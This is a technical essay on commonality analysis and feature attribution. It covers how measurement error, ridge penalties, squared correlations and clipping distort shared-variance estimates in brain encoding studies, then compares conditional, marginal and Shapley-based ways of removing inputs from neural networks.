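The bootstrap gives an interval for any part without a formula. The researcher draws n cases from the sample with replacement, recalculates the whole table, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results indicates the sampling error. However, the researcher can't use the interval to test whether a raw unique part differs from zero. Adding an input never worsens a least-squares fit to the same cases, so a raw unique part is never negative, and its interval lies above zero even if the input is useless.

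A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the target to break its connection with the inputs and recalculates the parts each time. The resulting distribution for C applies only to the case where neither input predicts the target. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so the true C is zero. In a sample of 100 cases, a chance correlation of 0.1 between the inputs produces a C of about 0.045. After shuffling, C is nearly always within a few thousandths of zero. C would therefore test as significantly positive in about half of all samples, those where the chance correlation is positive. This result correctly indicates that the inputs predict the target, but it doesn't prove that they overlap. A bootstrap interval for C is better suited to assessing overlap. Peres‐Neto and colleagues also provide a test of whether two parts differ from each other, which is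 often what researchers want to know.

### How measurement error creates unique parts

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't make the inputs more accurate. Reliability is the share of a reading's variance that comes from the thing being measured. Suppose the two inputs are both readings of the target, each with a reliability of 0.8 and independent error. Each reading then explains 0.8 of the target's variance, and the two readings correlate at 0.8. The two-input formula gives v(1,2) = 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.889, so U is 0.089 for each reading and C is 0.711.

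Both readings contain the same signal, and the second one helps because averaging the two cancels some of their errors. Its unique part is therefore evidence that another reading would improve predictions, but not that there is another cause. If each reading has reliability w, the unique part is w(1 - w) / (1 + w) and the shared part is 2w² / (1 + w).

| Reliability | U, each reading | C |
|---|---|---|
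| 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.40 | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
| 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.926 |

These values are exact for unlimited data. The false unique part is largest when reliability is about 0.41. It is smaller at much lower reliability because the readings explain too little for any part to be large, and at much higher reliability because they contain little error to average out.

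Collecting more data can make the problem worse by making a false unique part statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. In a sample of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49, and it fell to -0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a spurious significant relationship.

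They also calculated how often this would happen in more typical studies, where the input of interest is connected to the target only through the confounding cause. A sound test would give a false positive 5 percent of the time.

| Cases | Correlation of the confounder with the input and the target | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
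| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

At a reliability of 0.8, which is conventionally acceptable in psychology, a quarter of the tests in the largest study would be wrong. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent the measurement error explicitly, but these often need surprisingly large samples. The same problem arises if the noisy variable is a mediator, a step through which the input affects the target. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the correlations and the required test are the same whether or not the variable is a mediator.

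Noise in the target distorts the parts less than noise in the inputs does. If it is unrelated to the inputs, it lowers every R² by the same factor, so the parts keep their proportions but become harder to estimate.

### Simulated ecological communities

Researchers can check the whole procedure by testing it on data generated from known causes. Gilbert and Bennett (2010), in *Partitioning variation in ecological communities*, did this for the common ecological question of how much of the variation in species between sites is due to the environment and how much to location. These effects are hard to separate because neighbouring sites tend to have similar environments.

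They simulated communities, sampled them in several realistic ways, and compared the most widely used methods. One method uses the distances between sites to predict how much their species composition differs. The others are canonical analyses that represent location in different ways. One uses a smooth third-order polynomial surface. For two others, principal components of neighbour matrices and Moran's eigenvector maps, the researcher selects useful spatial patterns from a large set.

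No method recovered the environmental and spatial components correctly. Regression on distances underestimated the spatial component, and the canonical analyses consistently underestimated the environmental one. The two methods with large sets of spatial patterns often inflated R², apparently because they selected superfluous patterns, and changing the selection procedure didn't prevent this. How the sampling sites were arranged and the use of a linear model could also bias the results. Gilbert and Bennett concluded that several common applications were inappropriate, including conservation decisions based on the relative sizes of the components.

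Some of these errors can move credit from one block to another. Suppose a species prefers moderate temperatures. A straight-line model of temperature misses this, but if temperature varies smoothly across the region, a flexible set of spatial patterns can reproduce the preference. The analysis would then credit location with an effect of the environment. Adjusted R² can't correct for this because it accounts for the number of inputs, not the wrong model shape.

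### Predicting brain activity from a network

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use a network's internal features to predict brain activity. In a typical study, people listen to stories in a scanner, and a language model processes the same words. Researchers fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts the activity of each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) from the language model's internal features. If the predictions are good, researchers try to identify which information in the features makes them good. They compare the features with simpler descriptions of the same words or sounds and calculate how much of the explained variance the two share.

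*Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, an early example from 2015, used photographs of scenes. It points out that correlated features are most likely to produce shared variance when they are also related to brain activity. Natural speech has many correlated features. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* notes that the alternation of speech and silence is enough to make very different descriptions of speech correlate, and that larger datasets cannot reduce these correlations.

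The targets in these studies are also noisy, so R² is often below 0.1. Estimates of C are differences between small numbers, and seemingly minor choices in the calculation can change the estimates substantially.

### Held-out scores and ridge penalties

A language model may supply thousands of features for a few thousand moments of brain activity. Least squares could fit such data almost perfectly and still predict new data poorly, so researchers score their models on data held out from fitting. This removes the upward bias, but the scores are then too low, because a model fitted to limited data predicts worse than the best possible model. If the joint model's score falls short of its best possible value by more than the two separate models' shortfalls combined, the estimate of C is too high by the difference.

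Researchers also use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the squared error. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and usually improves held-out predictions, but it can create unique parts. Suppose one input could explain all the variance in the target, but the penalty halves its coefficient, so that it explains only 0.75 of the variance. If an exact copy of the input is added under the same penalty, each copy gets a coefficient of one third, and together they explain 0.889. The copy adds no information, but it weakens the effect of the penalty. Each copy therefore has a unique part of 0.139, and C is 0.611 instead of 1.

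In this example, the problem disappears if each fit has its own penalty, because doubling the penalty for the pair gives the same predictions as the single input. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, choose the penalty separately for each set of inputs. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* reuses the joint model's penalties in every smaller model, so that all the models use the same part of the feature space. It also corrects R² to remove biases that could produce nonsensical estimates of the parts. Reusing the joint model's penalties has a drawback, since they may be too strong for an input on its own, which would raise the unique parts and lower C.

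A single penalty for blocks of very different sizes can have the opposite effect. The penalty needed to control thousands of noisy features may almost eliminate the contribution of a small, useful block. The joint fit then gains little from including the small block, so the small block's information appears to be shared. Banded ridge regression avoids this by giving each block its own penalty. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) and *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* both use it.

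*RABBiT* (2026) avoids a large joint fit. It divides recordings from 20 people into three periods, using the first to fit an ordinary encoding model and adapt a new one, the second to learn how to combine their predictions, and the third only for scoring. The regression that combines the predictions has two inputs for each target instead of thousands. The new model's unique part was about 22 percent of the variance that any model could be expected to explain in the average activity of brain regions. This is the unique part of the new model's predictions given the other model's, and it may differ from the unique part of the features behind them.

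### Squared correlations

Many studies measure accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, then square that correlation to get explained variance. Kolling and Toneva (2026) use this method in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, with seven people listening to stories. They compare Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B with SCRIBE, which scores each word in context on 65 properties, such as how pleasant it is or whether it involves motion. The whole-brain results were as follows.

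| | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 0.039 |
| SCRIBE alone | 0.028 |
| Both together | 0.039 |
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | 0.011 |
| Unique to SCRIBE | 0.0007 |
| Shared | 0.028 |

The shared part is 71 percent of what LLaMA2-7B explains and 98 percent of what SCRIBE explains.

Once squared, a chance correlation counts as explained variance whether it was positive or negative. If a model predicts nothing, its squared correlation over T independent time points averages about 1 / (T - 1). C adds two such errors and subtracts one, so it is too high by about 1 / (T - 1) when neither model predicts anything, while the errors in the unique parts cancel on average. With 200 time points, this error in C would be about 0.005. It would be larger for brain scans, where successive measurements are not independent.

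Kolling and Toneva's significance test accounts for this bias. They shuffle blocks of the recording 1,000 times and recalculate the entire partition, including C, each time, so the shuffled results contain the same bias as the real ones. Shuffling in blocks also preserves the dependence between neighbouring time points. C was significantly above the shuffled values in every region they examined. They were right to test the shared part, but the test has the limitation described earlier and can't establish overlap by itself.

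The size of the overlap is less certain. Kolling and Toneva describe one penalty for each voxel, not one for each block, so the joint fit may have given too little weight to SCRIBE's 65 properties alongside the thousands of LLaMA2-7B features. This could make SCRIBE's unique part too small and C too large. SCRIBE also measures meaning imperfectly. Its scores reach 75 to 81 percent of the estimated ceiling for agreement with human judgments, so some of LLaMA2-7B's unique part may be semantic information that SCRIBE measures poorly, as in the example of the two readings. Kolling and Toneva suggest that the difference in context may also contribute, since LLaMA2-7B had at least 256 preceding words and SCRIBE had only ten tokens, or word fragments.

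Their study also shows that unique parts can understate how much correlated properties contribute together. Removing any one of the 65 properties lowered C by at most about 3 percent. Removing the top 20 together lowered it by 27 percent, whereas their separate reductions added up to 17 percent. When only one property was removed, the properties correlated with it still supplied much of its information.

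In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) multiply the correlation by its absolute value, which keeps its sign. Chance correlations then cancel on average, and the upward bias in C disappears. The study compared features from a language model and from Whisper, a speech recognition model, for three people listening to about 20 hours of podcasts. The shared part was the largest in about 65 percent of the voxels that the models predicted significantly.

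Han and colleagues take the result as support for the view that understanding speech relies on integrated processing of sound and meaning. But C would also be large if Whisper's features contained information about words and a brain region responded only to the words. An earlier study that used simpler descriptions of sound found less shared variance, and Han and colleagues attribute the difference to Whisper's richer features. If changing the features can change C this much while the brain stays the same, C is poor evidence about how the brain combines information.

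### Clipping negative scores

R² can be negative on held-out data, when the model predicts worse than always guessing the average. Shimizu and colleagues set such scores to zero because a negative amount of variance has no interpretation. A negative C, however, can be a valid result of suppression or interaction.

Clipping changes C, as a made-up example shows.

| | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | U₁ | U₂ | C |
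|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 0.05 | -0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | -0.02 | -0.01 |
| After clipping | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | -0.02 | 0.02 |

Clipping v(2) to zero halves the unique part of input 1 and changes C from negative to positive. If the joint score is negative instead, clipping it lowers C. Across many recording sites with no signal, clipping keeps the scores that are positive by chance and sets the negative ones to zero, so each score is too high on average. C adds the two single-input scores and subtracts only the joint score, so it tends to be too high, as with squared correlations.

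This matters for Shimizu and colleagues' study because most of their 1,268 electrodes lay outside the areas that respond to speech. They recorded nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast and compared three speech models with a set of interpretable features describing sound, phonemes, grammar and meaning. The interpretable features shared more than 95 percent of the variance that the models' earliest layers explained, and more than 75 percent of the variance that their latest layers explained. Clipping may have raised these percentages, by an amount that depends on how many scores were negative. Averaging the speech models' features over short stretches of time, instead of taking the last value in each, improved the models' predictions slightly and lowered the shared percentage, but left the main conclusions unchanged.

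Shimizu and colleagues caution that shared variance doesn't show that a speech model computes a particular feature or that the brain represents it in the same form. They suggest altering parts of the models to test such claims.

### The shared part as a remainder

With more than two blocks, some researchers calculate only the unique parts and call everything else shared. Guo and colleagues do this for the language model GPT-2 XL. They use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the network's activity as a large set of more interpretable features, then sort the features into five categories. The full model, which includes all five categories, explains 9.2% of the variance in brain activity.

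| Category | Explains alone | Unique part |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Prediction | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The unique parts add up to 0.066, which leaves 0.026, or 28 percent of the total, as shared variance. Guo and colleagues say this "likely reflects semantic-syntactic interactions", but their encoding model is a linear regression without interaction terms, so the shared variance cannot measure interactions between the categories.

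The remainder, 0.026, is the sum of the 26 shared parts that five categories produce, so it doesn't belong to any particular pair. The published figures imply that some of these parts are negative. The categories' separate scores add up to 0.108, only 0.016 more than the full model's score. That sum counts each shared part once for every category that shares it, so at least twice. If no shared part were negative, the excess would have to be at least 0.026.

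This inference relies on the semantic unique part, which is in doubt. The paper reports that a model without semantic features reaches a correlation of 0.189. Subtracting its square from 0.092 gives a semantic unique part of about 0.056 instead of 0.048, which reduces the remainder to about 0.018. The methods section gives another figure for the shared variance, about 22 percent. All these discrepancies affect the remainder, but the paper reports bootstrap intervals only for the unique parts.

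The explained variances in the table also match the squares of the average correlations. Squaring the average gives a different result from averaging the squares. For two voxels with correlations of 0 and 0.4, the first gives 0.04 and the second gives 0.08. The gap depends on how much accuracy varies between voxels, which may differ from one fit to another. Subtracting the explained variances of different fits therefore need not give the average of the parts computed for each voxel.

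Guo and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelled features by randomly changing 20 percent of the labels. This lowered the semantic unique part from 0.048 to 0.035, though it remained the largest. Errors in labelling features therefore affect the parts much as errors in measuring inputs do.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also finds the shared part by subtraction, but it calculates the unique parts differently. It regresses one set of features out of both the other set and the brain activity, then fits a regression to the residuals. The resulting R² is a proportion of the remaining variance in brain activity, so it must be multiplied by the fraction of variance that remains before it is subtracted from the total R². For the two readings with a reliability of 0.8, the unscaled figure for each would be 0.089 / 0.2 = 0.444. Subtracting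 it twice from 0.889 would give a shared part of zero instead of 0.711.

*Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* reports the square roots of the parts for comparison with correlations. The study uses features from a Japanese language model to predict the brain activity of eight people as they speak and listen in conversation. Taking square roots makes small parts look larger, and the results no longer add up to the square root of the total. For example, unique parts of 0.01 each and a shared part C of 0.04 become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4, but the square root of the original total, 0.06, is about 0.24. If C is negative, it has no real square root.

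The notation can also obscure the fact that the shared part, C, can be negative. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* writes C as the intersection of two sets, a common convention in this field. The subtraction is correct, but an intersection cannot have a negative size.

Unusually, *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* warns in its methods section that suppression can inflate the joint fit and thereby the unique parts of competing networks. The largest of these unique parts was only 0.019, so correcting it downward would strengthen the conclusion that the competitors add little. The warning omits that the method also gives some protection, because it allows only non-negative coefficients. A linear model with this restriction can't have a negative C when its two inputs are positively correlated.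 The restriction prevents a network from improving the fit by subtracting irrelevant variation from another, but it would also hide genuine suppression.

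## Removing an input from a neural network

For a linear regression, each v(S) can be found by refitting the model on the inputs in S, which takes a fraction of a second. A trained neural network needs a value for every input, so it can't be run on only some of them. To measure each input's contribution this way, one must first choose values to replace the missing inputs.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods all work by removing inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, what they score (such as a single prediction or accuracy over a dataset), and how they summarize the results in a list. The first two choices determine whether there is a shared part.

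### What to put in the empty slot

Suppose a network predicts a flat's price from its floor area and number of rooms, and we want the network's prediction from the area alone.

Refitting means training a new network on area alone. The resulting loss in accuracy is the LOCO score for rooms. This score describes the data, because the original network only provides the baseline accuracy. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) discusses a variant that shuffles the rooms column and then retrains. This makes the column useless but keeps the number of inputs the same.

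Conditional removal keeps the original network and fills the slot with room counts that are plausible for the area, such as one or two for a flat of 30 square metres. The prediction from the known inputs is the average output over these fillings:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Drawing plausible values for the missing input is the hard part. A common shortcut is to predict it from the other inputs and add the prediction error from another case. *Disentangled Feature Importance* points out that this works only if those errors are independent of the other inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, convert each input to a normal distribution and back afterwards, so that the new values stay within the observed range. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train either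 a generative network that fills in the missing inputs or a network that predicts the original network's output from partial inputs. All of these methods require fitting another model, which has its own errors.

Marginal removal fills the slot with the room count of a randomly chosen flat, whatever its area:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

One way to remove an input is to replace its value with one from another row of the data, regardless of the other inputs. The network may then have to estimate the price of a 30-square-metre flat with six rooms. This method takes little computation and is the default in SHAP, a popular software package for explaining predictions. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, replaces values in the same way but scores the input differently. The analyst shuffles the input's column, runs the network on the altered data and records how much the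 error rises.

A fixed baseline replaces the input's value with the same number every time, such as zero, the average or the value of a black pixel. The choice of number affects the attribution scores. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on data in which one input had a coefficient of 1 and an average of 2. That input's scores averaged about 2 with a baseline of zero, and centred on zero with the average as the baseline. Both sets of scores are correct, one relative to an input of zero and the other relative to a typical case.

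Gradient methods don't empty the slot. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one input, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to a small change but not how much of the prediction the input accounts for. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x - x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

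In practice, the software averages each input's slope over a series of points on the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies that average by the input's change from x′ to x. The resulting scores add up to f(x) - f(x′).

### The linear model under each rule

We can compare these rules on a network that has learned the earlier linear function, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, exactly. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is rho.

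For the best possible predictor under squared error, conditional removal and refitting give the same v(S), because averaging its predictions over the unknown inputs gives the best prediction from the known ones. Frye and colleagues checked a version of this on survey data about drug use, predicting whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They fitted a separate random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to each of the 1,024 subsets of answers, and got much the same scores as from conditional removal applied to a single forest.

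When only x₁ is known, conditional removal predicts (b₁ + rho b₂)x₁, which includes what x₁ implies about x₂. Scored by accuracy, it therefore gives the shared part derived earlier:

C = rho²(b₁² + b₂²) + 2 rho b₁b₂

Marginal removal replaces x₂ by its overall average, zero, so the prediction is b₁x₁. The error that remains is b₂x₂ plus the noise. Subtracting its variance from the variance of the target gives

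v(1) = b₁² + 2 rho b₁b₂

v(2) = b₂² + 2 rho b₁b₂

C = v(1) + v(2) - v(1,2) = 2 rho b₁b₂

The unique parts are now b₁² and b₂², without the factor of 1 - rho². In DIP terms, marginal removal eliminates the cross-predictability and keeps the covariance. The table applies both rules to the three functions from the earlier table and to the best linear model for two inputs that each correlate at 0.6 with the target.

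| b₁ | b₂ | rho | C, refitting or conditional removal | C, marginal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | -0.80 |
| 1 | -0.8 | 0.8 | -0.23 | -1.28 |
| 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.9 | 0.341 | 0.180 |

Marginal removal describes the network correctly in the first row, where the network ignores input 2 and the inputs therefore share no explained variance. In the third row, the explained variance of input 1 alone is 1 - 1.28 = -0.28, so the network without input 2 does worse than always guessing the average. This happens because marginal removal leaves input 1's coefficient at 1, which suits a model that also subtracts 0.8x₂.

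Frye and colleagues found the same effect in a network that classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as young or old from closely correlated lengths and weights. Marginal removal gave one measurement a large negative share of the network's accuracy. They consider this a failure of the method, since a useful measurement should not appear to harm the model. The linear example shows that this can happen even when the network behaves well on unusual inputs.

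The result changes again if we score a single prediction instead of accuracy. Under marginal removal, learning x₁ moves the prediction by b₁x₁ whether or not x₂ is already known, so there is no shared part. If the inputs have nonzero means, the score for x_j is b_j(x_j - mean). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for linear models in general. Using a fixed baseline r gives b_j(x_j - r_j). Integrated gradients gives the same score because the slope is b_j everywhere on the line from r to x.

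The covariance term in the accuracy scores comes from squaring the sum of the two contributions. A single prediction is just that sum, so it has no covariance term.

Conditional removal keeps a shared part even for a single prediction. Learning x₁ first changes the prediction by (b₁ + rho b₂)x₁, while learning x₁ last changes it by b₁(x₁ - rho x₂). The difference, rho(b₂x₁ + b₁x₂), is the shared part, which is credited to whichever input is learned first. For the model in the last row of the table and a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 0.632. Conditional removal assigns 0.032 to each input and leaves 0.568 shared, while marginal removal assigns 0.316 to each input.

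US rules entitle refused credit applicants to an explanation, so lenders have a practical use for scores without a shared part. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would accept. In a linear model, each input's score is its coefficient times the difference between the two applicants' values for that input. If the model also contains an interaction, b₁₂x₁x₂, the scores depend on the order in which the inputs are changed from one applicant's values to the other's. The amount affected by the order is b₁₂ times the product of the two differences, and they divide it between the inputs by averaging over the orders. Using a baseline therefore removes the sharing caused by correlation, but not the order dependence caused by interactions.

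### Near-copies and the factor of two

Permutation importance can also account for the correlation between inputs. Conditional permutation replaces x₁ with a random value drawn from its distribution given x₂, then measures the rise in squared error. Given x₂, the real value and its replacement each have a variance of 1 - rho², so their difference has a variance of 2(1 - rho²) and the score is 2b₁²(1 - rho²). Ordinary permutation draws the replacement without regard to x₂, so the difference has a variance of 2 and the score is 2b₁².

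Hooker and Mentch prove both results for least-squares models and show that the LOCO score, b₁²(1 - rho²), is half the conditional permutation score. LOCO uses the best prediction from the remaining inputs, so its score counts only the error from losing the real value. Permutation also adds error from the random replacement, which doubles the score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* extends this to best predictors of any shape, showing that half the conditional permutation score targets the same quantity as LOCO, the average variance left in the prediction once all the other inputs are fixed.

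The scores for an input with a coefficient of 1 are as follows.

| rho | LOCO | Conditional permutation | Ordinary permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

If both inputs have a coefficient of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, together they explain a variance of 3.98, but their LOCO scores add up to only 0.04. The low scores are correct for someone deciding whether to stop collecting one measurement, since the other would do nearly as well. But someone who discarded every input with a low score would lose almost everything the network can predict.

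Hooker and Mentch regard removing pairs of inputs together and retraining as the most reliable check for this. They also note that one could divide the conditional score by the variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. In the linear case, this turns b₁²(1 - rho²) back into b₁². *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) develops "decorrelated LOCO", which also aims to remove the influence of correlation from the score. For near-copies, however, the unexplained variance is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any error, and the data hardly determine the separate coefficients.

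Ordinary permutation avoids the collapse, but its scores for single inputs leave out the shared part. In the example with rho = 0.99, each input scores 2. Shuffling both columns together, so that each pair of values stays intact, gives 7.96. This is 3.96 more than the sum of the separate scores. The difference is twice the marginal C, and it can't be calculated from those two scores alone.

### Combinations that never occur

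Marginal removal and ordinary permutation both break the link between inputs and then run the network on the resulting data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model evaluate pregnant men about as often as pregnant women.

Training adjusts a network only on the cases in the data, so it doesn't directly constrain the output for combinations of inputs that don't occur there. If two inputs are exact copies of each other, for example, the functions 0.6x₁, 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 10x₁ - 9.4x₂ give identical predictions for every real case. Their ordinary permutation scores for input 1 are 0.72, 0.18 and 200, while LOCO and conditional permutation give zero for all three functions.

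Integrated gradients has the same weakness. With a baseline of zero, it assigns input 1 a score of 0.6x₁, 0.3x₁ or 10x₁, depending on the function. Methods based on local slopes stay close to real cases, which is why Hooker and Mentch say they don't suffer from extrapolation. But a slope still measures what would happen if one input changed while its copy stayed fixed, which never happens in the data. Slopes at real cases can also miss a threshold that lies some distance from all of them.

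To see how much extrapolation matters in practice, Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had coefficients of 1, and only the first two were correlated. They trained networks with 20 hidden units, random forests and linear regressions on repeated simulations of 2,000 cases each. Without correlation, permutation importance ranked the inputs correctly for all three kinds of model. With a correlation of 0.9, it still did so for the linear regressions, but for the networks and forests it ranked the first two inputs above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2.

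They traced the error to corners of the input space that contained no data. In a simpler test where the target depended on only one of two correlated inputs, the predictions of 100 networks differed much more away from the data than within it. This variation made the shuffled inputs look more important. The forests were instead consistently biased, because in an empty corner a decision tree can only predict averages from the nearest regions that contain data.

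Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test with networks that explained about 99 percent of the variance. Ordinary permutation gave the first two inputs scores close to 0.167, the value for uncorrelated inputs, whereas the forests' scores rose. They still call the networks' scores wrong, because the correct value for conditional permutation is 0.033. But 0.167 is exactly what 2b² gives for inputs with a variance of one twelfth, so these networks had extrapolated correctly, and the disagreement is about which quantity to measure.

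The same distinction helps interpret their results for real house prices in Boston. For a neural network, highway access scored about four times as high with ordinary permutation as with their restricted method. A perfectly linear network would show the same gap if the other inputs predicted 75 percent of the variance in highway access, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the network extrapolated badly. For a regression with interaction terms, land zoned for large plots scored about 220 with ordinary permutation and 0.72 with the restricted method. That ratio is about 300, and 220 is more than twice the total variance of the prices, so extrapolation is a much more likely explanation here.

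For one house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), that regression predicted 6.0. SHAP gave the local tax rate a score of 448, because the model predicted prices as low as -1,000 for some of the spliced inputs. The regression fit held-out data best of the three models that Borgonovo and colleagues tested, so good test accuracy does not rule out such extreme scores.

### True to the model or true to the data

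Conditional removal is also called observational or on-manifold removal, and marginal removal is also called interventional or off-manifold removal. The manifold is the region in which real data lie. Researchers have disagreed since about 2019 about which rule to use.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal removal. Their example is the function f = x₁ with two binary inputs that are always equal. The function does not depend on input 2, yet conditional removal with Shapley averaging gives that input half the credit. The same problem occurs in the earlier model with coefficients of 0.6 and zero. Input 2 has the zero coefficient, but it alone explains 0.356 of the variance under conditional removal.

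Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of the person or object from the number entered into the program. Changing that number doesn't change the other inputs, so they should keep their usual distribution. In the language of causal inference, this is an intervention on the program's input, and marginal removal computes its effect exactly, however the properties influence one another in the world. SHAP's inventors had justified marginal removal only as an approximation to conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is itself the right quantity and that efforts to "improve" it were a mistake.

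Frye and colleagues answer that a network's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. Other inputs reveal much about a person's sex, so a network can use them instead. Conditional removal gave the two networks similar scores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the same weakness in marginal scores as a way to hide a model's bias on purpose.

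A second experiment tested whether each rule could explain why a case was unusual. Frye and colleagues generated cases with 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, and in 1 percent of them the first five readings showed the opposite value. A model identified these outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five readings had the highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The error rate with conditional removal was far lower. Marginal removal combines readings from different cases, which breaks the agreement between readings and creates new outliers during the explanation.

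Covert and colleagues also favour conditional removal, arguing that it is the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability. If the network's output is a probability, its output for a subset of the inputs should be the probability given that subset, and other ways of filling in the removed inputs don't guarantee this.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested two cases. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the scores should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug's success cares little about any particular model, so the scores should be true to the data.

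They fitted a logistic regression to loan data from a lending website, then set each applicant's inputs to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring input. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the inputs were ordered by marginal score. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's marginal score is by definition the change in output from setting that input to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one input without affecting the others.

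The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes the lasso had left out. But marginal scores did about as well when applied to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

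Marginal and conditional removal both have drawbacks. With marginal removal, an input that the network doesn't use gets a score of zero, but two networks that give the same outputs on every real case can get different scores, and some of the difference may come from cases that cannot exist. Conditional removal gives such networks the same scores, but can't show which of several correlated inputs a network uses. Its scores also depend on which inputs the analyst includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of a mortality model that didn't use it, body mass index received credit and the scores of the other inputs fell.

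*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which replaces the removed inputs with the values they would take if someone had intervened to set the remaining inputs. If two inputs are correlated only because they have a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result is the same as with marginal removal. If input 1 affects input 2, setting input 1 also changes input 2, so input 1 gets credit for its indirect effect too. The method requires knowledge of the causal relations among the inputs, which usually can't be determined from the data alone.

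Even then, the scores concern the network's output, not the target. An input is causally relevant in the sense of *Null importance* (2026) only if setting it to a different value would change the distribution of the target.

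## Dividing the shared credit among inputs

A commonality table leaves the shared parts unassigned. Most people who explain a network want one score per input, with scores that add up to what the inputs explain together, so they need a rule for dividing the shared parts. The usual rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members by having them join one at a time, crediting each with what it adds, and averaging that credit over all possible orders. For a regression or a network, the inputs are the members and v(S) is the proceeds of a group S.

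### Equal shares of every shared part

With two inputs there are only two orders. Input 1 adds v(1) = U₁ + C if it enters first, and U₁ if it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average:

φ₁ = ½(U₁ + C) + ½U₁ = U₁ + C/2

Input 2 gets U₂ + C/2 in the same way. The Shapley value is therefore commonality analysis with the shared part cut in half.

For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ C_S / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain input i

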